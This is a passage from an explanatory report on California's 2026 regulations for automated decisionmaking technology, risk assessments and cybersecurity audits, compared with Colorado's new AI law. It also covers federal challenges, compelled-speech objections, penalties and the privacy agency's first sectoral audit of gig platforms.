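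The critics have a stronger point about reviewers who are conscientious but trust the software too much. A recruiter could spend five minutes on each application, agree with the software every time and still pass the test, because the test does not measure how independent her judgment is. The rules also set no minimum review time and don't require the business to record how often reviewers disagree with the software. A business that wrongly decides its tool is not ADMT will not send a Pre-use Notice, so the people affected may never learn that they have grounds to complain.

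### Colorado's broader test

Colorado has chosen a test that is harder for a reviewer to avoid. Governor Jared Polis signed the state's new law on May 14, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The law replaces an earlier AI act and is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, the same day as California's ADMT deadline.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision. The output must be more than a minor factor and must affect the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking people. A tool whose output has this effect is covered even if a human is involved. The law also covers insurance and essential government services, which California's ADMT rules do not.

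If the 1,000 applicants lived in Colorado, the employer would have to tell them in advance that it uses the software, but a prominent public notice would be enough. Within 30 days of rejecting the 950, it would have to send each of them a plain-language description of the decision and the software's part in it. It would have to do the same for the 49 the recruiter rejected if their scores materially influenced her choice. California doesn't require these descriptions, and its rules may not cover the 49.

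In Colorado, people who receive an adverse decision can ask how to correct inaccurate data and request "meaningful human review", but they have no general right to opt out beforehand. The reviewer must have training, consider the primary evidence and not default to the system's output. The last requirement addresses automation bias more directly than anything in California's test. But the business must provide the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", a limit California's appeal exception does not have. Colorado also excludes activities related to fraud-prevention technology, so the landlord's fraud checks might be exempt there but not in California.

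Colorado's law covers more decisions and does more for people after a rejection, while California's regulations let some people avoid the software. But California's hiring exception removes that option for many job applicants, so Colorado's law is probably more useful to them.

### The position in December 2026

As of early December 2026, businesses have less than four weeks until the ADMT deadline. The California Privacy Protection Agency lists the rulemaking as complete. In its guidance on the 2026 changes, the agency warns businesses that separate requirements and deadlines may apply to ADMT and refers them to the full text. Its replies to comments give more help with borderline cases, but they only explain the rules and are not rules themselves.

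The federal government has opposed some state AI regulation, but the best-known dispute is over Colorado's. In December 2025 President Donald Trump issued an executive order that criticized Colorado's earlier AI act and directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal deregulatory policy. In April 2026 an AI developer sued to overturn that act, and the Justice Department intervened in support, according to Holland & Knight (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine identified the developer as xAI and warned in May that the case could also delay Colorado's new law.

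The lawsuit did not target California's rules, but the order's instruction to agencies is not limited to Colorado. An executive order can't override state law by itself, so opponents would need a court ruling, an act of Congress or a valid federal regulation. Opponents would also have to show that California's privacy rules are the kind of AI law the order targets. California could point out that its final text does not use the term "artificial intelligence", though opponents could answer that the agency has confirmed that the rules apply when ADMT relies on AI.

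## Risk assessments, cybersecurity audits and enforcement

The risk assessment rules apply more widely than the ADMT rules, because a business can need an assessment even if it makes no automated decisions. In 2025 the agency removed worker monitoring and AI training from the ADMT rules, but both can still require an assessment. Businesses send the agency only a short summary of their risk assessments and a certificate that they completed their cybersecurity audit. The agency must request any further information.

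### What triggers a risk assessment

Section 7150 of the California Privacy Protection Agency's regulations lists six activities that require a risk assessment:

1. selling or sharing personal information;
2. processing sensitive personal information;
3. using ADMT for a significant decision, such as whom to hire;
4. using automated processing to infer traits such as ability, health or reliability from systematic observation of workers, students or applicants;
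5. using automated processing to infer such traits from a person's presence in a sensitive location;
6. processing personal information to train certain systems, including ADMT for significant decisions and facial or emotion recognition.

Behavioral advertising is no longer a separate trigger, but the first trigger still covers advertising that relies on shared data. In one example from the regulations, a budgeting app needs an assessment because it uses its customers' financial information to show them payday loan advertisements on other websites.

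The second trigger applies regardless of how many people are involved. A dating app needs an assessment if it plans to send its users' precise locations, ethnicity and medical information to an analytics company. Employers do not need one to use workers' sensitive information only for routine purposes such as payroll, benefits, checking work authorization or providing legally required accommodations.

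The fourth trigger does not depend on any decision. Suppose a warehouse tracks its employees' movements all day and uses software to estimate how productive each one is. If a manager properly reviews the estimates before deciding anything, the software is not ADMT, but the warehouse still needs a risk assessment.

Sensitive locations include healthcare facilities, pharmacies, shelters, food pantries, schools, union offices and places of worship. The November 2024 draft covered any place open to the public, with the example of a grocery chain that tracked shoppers' phones by Wi-Fi. The final text drops that example, but the chain might still need an assessment if its tracking reveals precise locations, which are sensitive information. A company that only delivers goods or drives people to a sensitive location does not trigger the location rule.

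In the draft, whether training a system required a risk assessment depended on what the system was capable of doing, and generative models such as large language models were specifically included. In the final text, it depends on what the business intends. A company that trains a general chatbot on personal information doesn't need an assessment for that reason alone, but it does if it plans to market the model for making hiring decisions without human involvement. Intent includes letting others use a system for a listed purpose, so a developer can't avoid the rule by leaving the hiring to its customers.

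### What a business must assess

Section 7152 sets out the assessment in nine parts. The employer in the earlier example, whose software rejects 950 of 1,000 job applicants, would have to:

1. state its purpose specifically, for example to choose 50 applicants for a recruiter to read, and not just "to improve our services";
2. list the categories of personal information it will use, and the minimum it needs for that purpose;
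3. describe how it will collect, use and keep the information, how many people it affects, what it tells them and who else receives the data, as well as the software's logic, limitations and output;
4. identify the benefits to itself, the applicants, other stakeholders and the public;
5. identify the negative impacts on applicants' privacy, and what causes them;
6. identify its planned safeguards;
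7. record whether it will go ahead;
8. name the people who provided information for the assessment;
9. record the date of approval and the names and positions of those who reviewed or approved it.

At least one approver must have a say in whether the processing goes ahead. Employees whose jobs involve the processing must also take part in the risk assessment. The business may choose to consult outside experts, consumer groups or some of the people affected.

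The regulations suggest negative impacts to consider in the fifth part, including data breaches, unlawful discrimination, loss of control over information, coerced consent, and economic, physical, reputational or psychological harm. The employer might identify a risk that the software unlawfully rejects older applicants, and plan to test for it. The draft would have required the employer to say whether it had evaluated the software for accuracy and discrimination. In the final text, policies to ensure that a tool works and does not unlawfully discriminate are only one safeguard a business may consider.

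A business must write a risk assessment report, but the report does not have to include the benefits or the negative impacts. The agency removed the requirement to document them to "simplify implementation". The business must still identify and weigh both, but an outsider reading the report might see only what the business planned to do, how it would protect people and that it decided to proceed. This makes it much harder to check whether the business weighed the risks honestly.

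### Suppliers, updates and deadlines

Many employers buy their screening software and know little about how it works. Section 7153 therefore requires a business that supplies ADMT to other businesses for significant decisions to give them all the facts it has that they need for their own risk assessments. This applies only if the supplier trained the ADMT on personal information. The agency dropped a draft requirement that suppliers also explain any limits on how customers should use the technology, but suppliers may still have to disclose some of those limits if customers need them for their risk assessments. Unlike the rules on Pre-use Notices and access requests, section 7153 has no exception for trade secrets.

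A business must review each assessment at least every three years. If a material change increases the risks or weakens the safeguards, the business must update the assessment as soon as feasible and within 45 calendar days. Numerous consumer complaints about privacy risks can count as such a change. Many businesses will probably record the original negative impacts anyway, because without a record they would find it hard to tell whether those impacts had grown.

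One assessment can cover several similar activities with similar risks. A business can also reuse an assessment it prepared under another state's law if it adds anything else California requires. It must keep every version for five years or as long as the processing continues, whichever is longer.

Since January 1, 2026, businesses have had to complete an assessment before they start any of the six activities. For activities they began before that date and have continued, they have until December 31, 2027. An employer that has used its screening software since 2025 must start giving applicants a Pre-use Notice in January 2027, but it has almost another year to assess the software's risks.

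The first submission, covering assessments from 2026 and 2027, is due by April 1, 2028. After that, businesses must file by April 1 following any year in which they conduct an assessment. Each submission lists a contact, the period it covers, the number of assessments for each trigger and the categories of personal information involved. An executive responsible for risk assessment compliance must declare under penalty of perjury that the information is correct.

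### What the 2025 revision removed

The California Privacy Protection Agency's November 2024 draft would also have required businesses to send the agency an abridged version of each assessment, identifying the trigger, the purpose, the categories of information and the safeguards. The agency would have received basic descriptions of thousands of data uses without requesting them.

In its final statement of reasons, the California Privacy Protection Agency said it removed the requirement to submit abridged risk assessments after commenters asked it to reduce the work involved. It considered the remaining information enough to check compliance and to write the public summary of risk assessments that the CCPA requires. But Proposition 24 called for businesses to submit risk assessments regularly, and the agency can learn very little about what businesses assessed from a count and an attestation.

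The agency also removed a ban from section 7154. The draft stated that a business "must not process personal information" for any of the listed activities if the risks to consumers' privacy outweighed the benefits. The final version states only that the goal of an assessment is to restrict or prohibit such processing, which is close to the wording of Proposition 24. The agency explained that it wanted to put the statutory goal and the requirements in one place, but that does not explain why it removed the ban.

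The ban would rarely have stopped a business by itself, because the business weighs the risks and benefits and can usually find enough benefits. It would have mattered more when the agency disagreed with the result, since the agency could have treated the processing itself as a violation. The agency now has to rely on other rules. The most useful is probably section 7002, which requires a business's use of personal information to be reasonably necessary and proportionate to its purpose. One factor in that test is the possible negative impact on consumers, so a business that goes ahead with a very harmful use for a small benefit could still break the law. However, the agency would have to prove more than that the risks outweighed the benefits.

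### The compelled speech objection

The First Amendment limits the government's power to force people and companies to speak. Alastair Mactaggart objected to the Pre-use Notice on these grounds, and opponents can make the same objection to risk assessments, because the state is making businesses form opinions about the harm they cause.

The best precedent for opponents is a lawsuit by NetChoice, a trade association of online businesses, against another California law, the Age-Appropriate Design Code Act. That act required online businesses to report on whether their services could expose children to harmful material. In August 2024 a federal appeals court upheld the part of an injunction that blocked the reporting requirement but lifted much of the rest of the injunction. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, Judge Milan Smith (2024) found that the requirement probably violated the First Amendment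 because it made businesses give the government their opinions about harmful content. The opinion did not rule out requirements to report other kinds of risk. NetChoice (2026) noted in a brief that the district court had since blocked the rest of the act.

At the April 2025 meeting, the agency's lawyers had answered Mactaggart only in general terms. The final text gives the agency a better answer, because the assessments it requires concern what a business does with personal information, while the children's law concerned what people might see online. The agency also deleted two examples of harm that came closer to regulating content: disclosing what someone reads or watches in a way that discourages free expression, and repeatedly showing alcohol advertisements to people who visit websites about substance abuse.

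A business also no longer has to put its views on benefits and harms in a report that the state can demand. This considerably weakens the comparison with the children's law, although the agency's stated reason for the change was simplification, not free speech. Opponents could still argue that the duty to identify harms compels an opinion, but that case seems harder to win because the business doesn't have to express the opinion to anyone outside the company.

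### Which businesses need a cybersecurity audit

The audit rules apply to fewer businesses than the CCPA as a whole. Under section 7120, a business needs an audit if it earned at least half of its revenue in the preceding year from selling or sharing personal information. It also needs one if it meets the CCPA's revenue test of about $26.6 million and in the preceding year processed either:

- the personal information of 250,000 or more consumers or households; or
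- the sensitive personal information of 50,000 or more consumers.

A small data broker that earns most of its money by selling data needs a cybersecurity audit whatever its revenue. A retailer with $40 million in revenue needs one if it has data on 300,000 Californians, but not if it has data on only 200,000 and sensitive data on fewer than 50,000.

The agency phased in the audits by revenue, so that the largest businesses go first:

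| Annual gross revenue | Period of the first audit | First report and certification due |
|---|---|---|
| More than $100 million in 2026 | January 1, 2027 to January 1, 2028 | April 1, 2028 |
| $50 million to $100 million in 2027 | January 1, 2028 to January 1, 2029 | April 1, 2029 |
| Less than $50 million in 2028 | January 1, 2029 to January 1, 2030 | April 1, 2030 |

The audits due in 2028 cover a period that starts in less than four weeks. A large business that doesn't keep good security records from January 2027 may struggle to give its auditor the evidence for that year.

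### How the audit works

The auditor can be an employee or an outsider, but must know cybersecurity and auditing and be free from the business's influence. An auditor can recommend improvements as part of the findings but must not help develop or run the security program under review, so the person who set up a company's access controls can't audit them. If the business uses internal auditors, the most senior one must report to an executive who is not directly responsible for cybersecurity. Such an executive must also set that auditor's pay and do any performance review.

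The business must give the auditor all relevant information the auditor requests. The findings must rely mainly on evidence such as documents, tests and interviews, not on management's assurances.

Section 7123 lists 18 components of a security program. They include multi-factor authentication, encryption, limits on who can see personal information, software updates, penetration testing (authorized attempts to break in), staff training, oversight of suppliers, disposal of old data, incident response and backups. The auditor decides which of them apply. The draft would have required an explanation whenever a component did not apply, including how the business's other safeguards provided at least equivalent security. The agency removed this requirement after commenters objected to the work it would involve.

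The audit report must describe the evidence, explain how effective each applicable component is and identify the gaps that the auditor believes increase the risk to personal information. It must also include the business's plan and timetable for closing those gaps. The agency rejected some commenters' request to accept any business that used a recognized security framework, because following a framework is not the same as having an independent audit. But a business can reuse an audit based on the National Institute of Standards and Technology's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 if that audit meets all of California's requirements.

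By April 1 each year, an executive responsible for audit compliance must certify under penalty of perjury that the business completed the audit and did not try to influence the auditor. The business files this certification but not the audit report. A business whose audit found serious weaknesses can therefore truthfully file the same certification as one whose audit found none, although the CCPA separately requires both to maintain reasonable security.

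### Why boards no longer have to be involved

Under the draft, internal auditors would have reported to the company's board, which would also have evaluated them and set their pay. The board would have received the audit, and one member would have certified that they had reviewed and understood the findings.

Commenters opposed mandatory board oversight, and some proposed that internal auditors report to a senior executive outside cybersecurity instead. The agency largely agreed, arguing that sending the audit report to senior management would still keep decisionmakers informed and encourage businesses to spend enough on security, while making it easier for them to comply.

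The change keeps much of the auditor's independence but makes it easier to keep bad findings from the board. The only person who must receive the report is an executive directly responsible for the cybersecurity program, who may have the most to lose from its findings. The executive who signs the certificate needs "sufficient knowledge" of the audit, but no longer has to confirm that they reviewed and understood the findings. Well-run companies will probably tell their boards about serious weaknesses anyway, so the draft would have mattered most at companies that don't.

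### Penalties and investigations

Proposition 24 set a maximum fine of $2,500 per violation, or $7,500 if the violation is intentional or involves a person the business knows is under 16. Adjusted for inflation, the maximums have been $2,663 and $7,988 since January 2025. The agency can impose these fines after an administrative hearing, and the attorney general can seek the same amounts in court. Consumers can sue under the CCPA only over certain data breaches, so a rejected job applicant who never received a Pre-use Notice can complain to the agency but can't sue under the act.

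If the employer in the hiring example gave none of its 1,000 applicants a Pre-use Notice, and the agency counted each applicant as a separate violation, the maximum fine would be about $2.7 million, or $8 million if the violations were intentional.

In May 2026 the attorney general announced a proposed $12.75 million settlement with a connected vehicle services provider over its collection, retention, use and disclosure of data. The law firm Pillsbury's blog, *Articles Posted in Privacy*, called it the largest CCPA penalty to date and the first data minimization case. The settlement suggests that the state can punish excessive uses of data without the ban that the agency dropped from section 7154, though the case did not arise from the new duties on ADMT or audits.

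The agency and the attorney general can demand a business's risk assessment reports at any time. The business has 30 calendar days to provide them, up from 10 business days in the draft. The agency chose 30 days partly to match Colorado's privacy rules. The regulations have no similar deadline for handing over cybersecurity audit reports, so the agency would have to obtain those through an investigation or its own audit.

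The agency can open an investigation after a complaint or on its own initiative. It may consider how recently a requirement took effect and whether the business tried in good faith to comply, which should help businesses that make honest mistakes in the first months. If the agency and the business settle, the board must approve the order and the agency must make it public.

### The agency's own audits

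The agency's audits of businesses are separate from the cybersecurity audits. A business arranges and pays for its own cybersecurity audit, which covers only security. Under section 7304, the agency's staff can audit a business's compliance with any part of the CCPA, with or without warning. They can do so to investigate a possible violation, because the business has a poor record, or because its use of data presents a significant risk. If the business refuses to cooperate, the agency can issue a subpoena or seek a warrant.

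The California Privacy Protection Agency formally launched an Audits Division in February 2026, according to Skadden's *CalPrivacy’s New Audits Division Launches Its First Sectoral Audit* (2026). On July 21, the agency announced the division's first formal audit, which covers major gig economy platforms, including transportation, delivery and task apps (California Privacy Protection Agency, 2026). It also plans to audit other sectors. Hall and Henderson (2026), in *CalPrivacy Targets Gig Economy Platforms In First CCPA Sectoral Audit*, attributed the choice of sector to hundreds of consumer complaints and to comments during rulemaking.

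The audit examines whether platforms answer access requests on time and in full, according to Pillsbury's *CalPrivacy Launches First Formal Privacy Audit, Targeting Gig Economy Platforms* (2026). It covers the rights of customers and the independent contractors who work through the apps. Skadden compared it to the Federal Trade Commission's market studies, which collect information from several companies in an industry. Willkie's *California’s privacy protection agency launches first sectoral privacy audit of gig platforms* (2026) reported that the agency also hopes to agree on fixes with the platforms and highlight good practices. The audit is therefore more like an inspection than a prosecution, though the agency could still pursue violations it finds.

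The audit began more than five months before the ADMT deadline, so it tests the CCPA's older right of access. From January 1, 2027, a driver whose pay an app sets automatically will also be able to ask how the app calculated it. A platform that can't properly answer ordinary access requests will probably find these new requests harder, because it must explain the software's logic as well as retrieve the driver's data.
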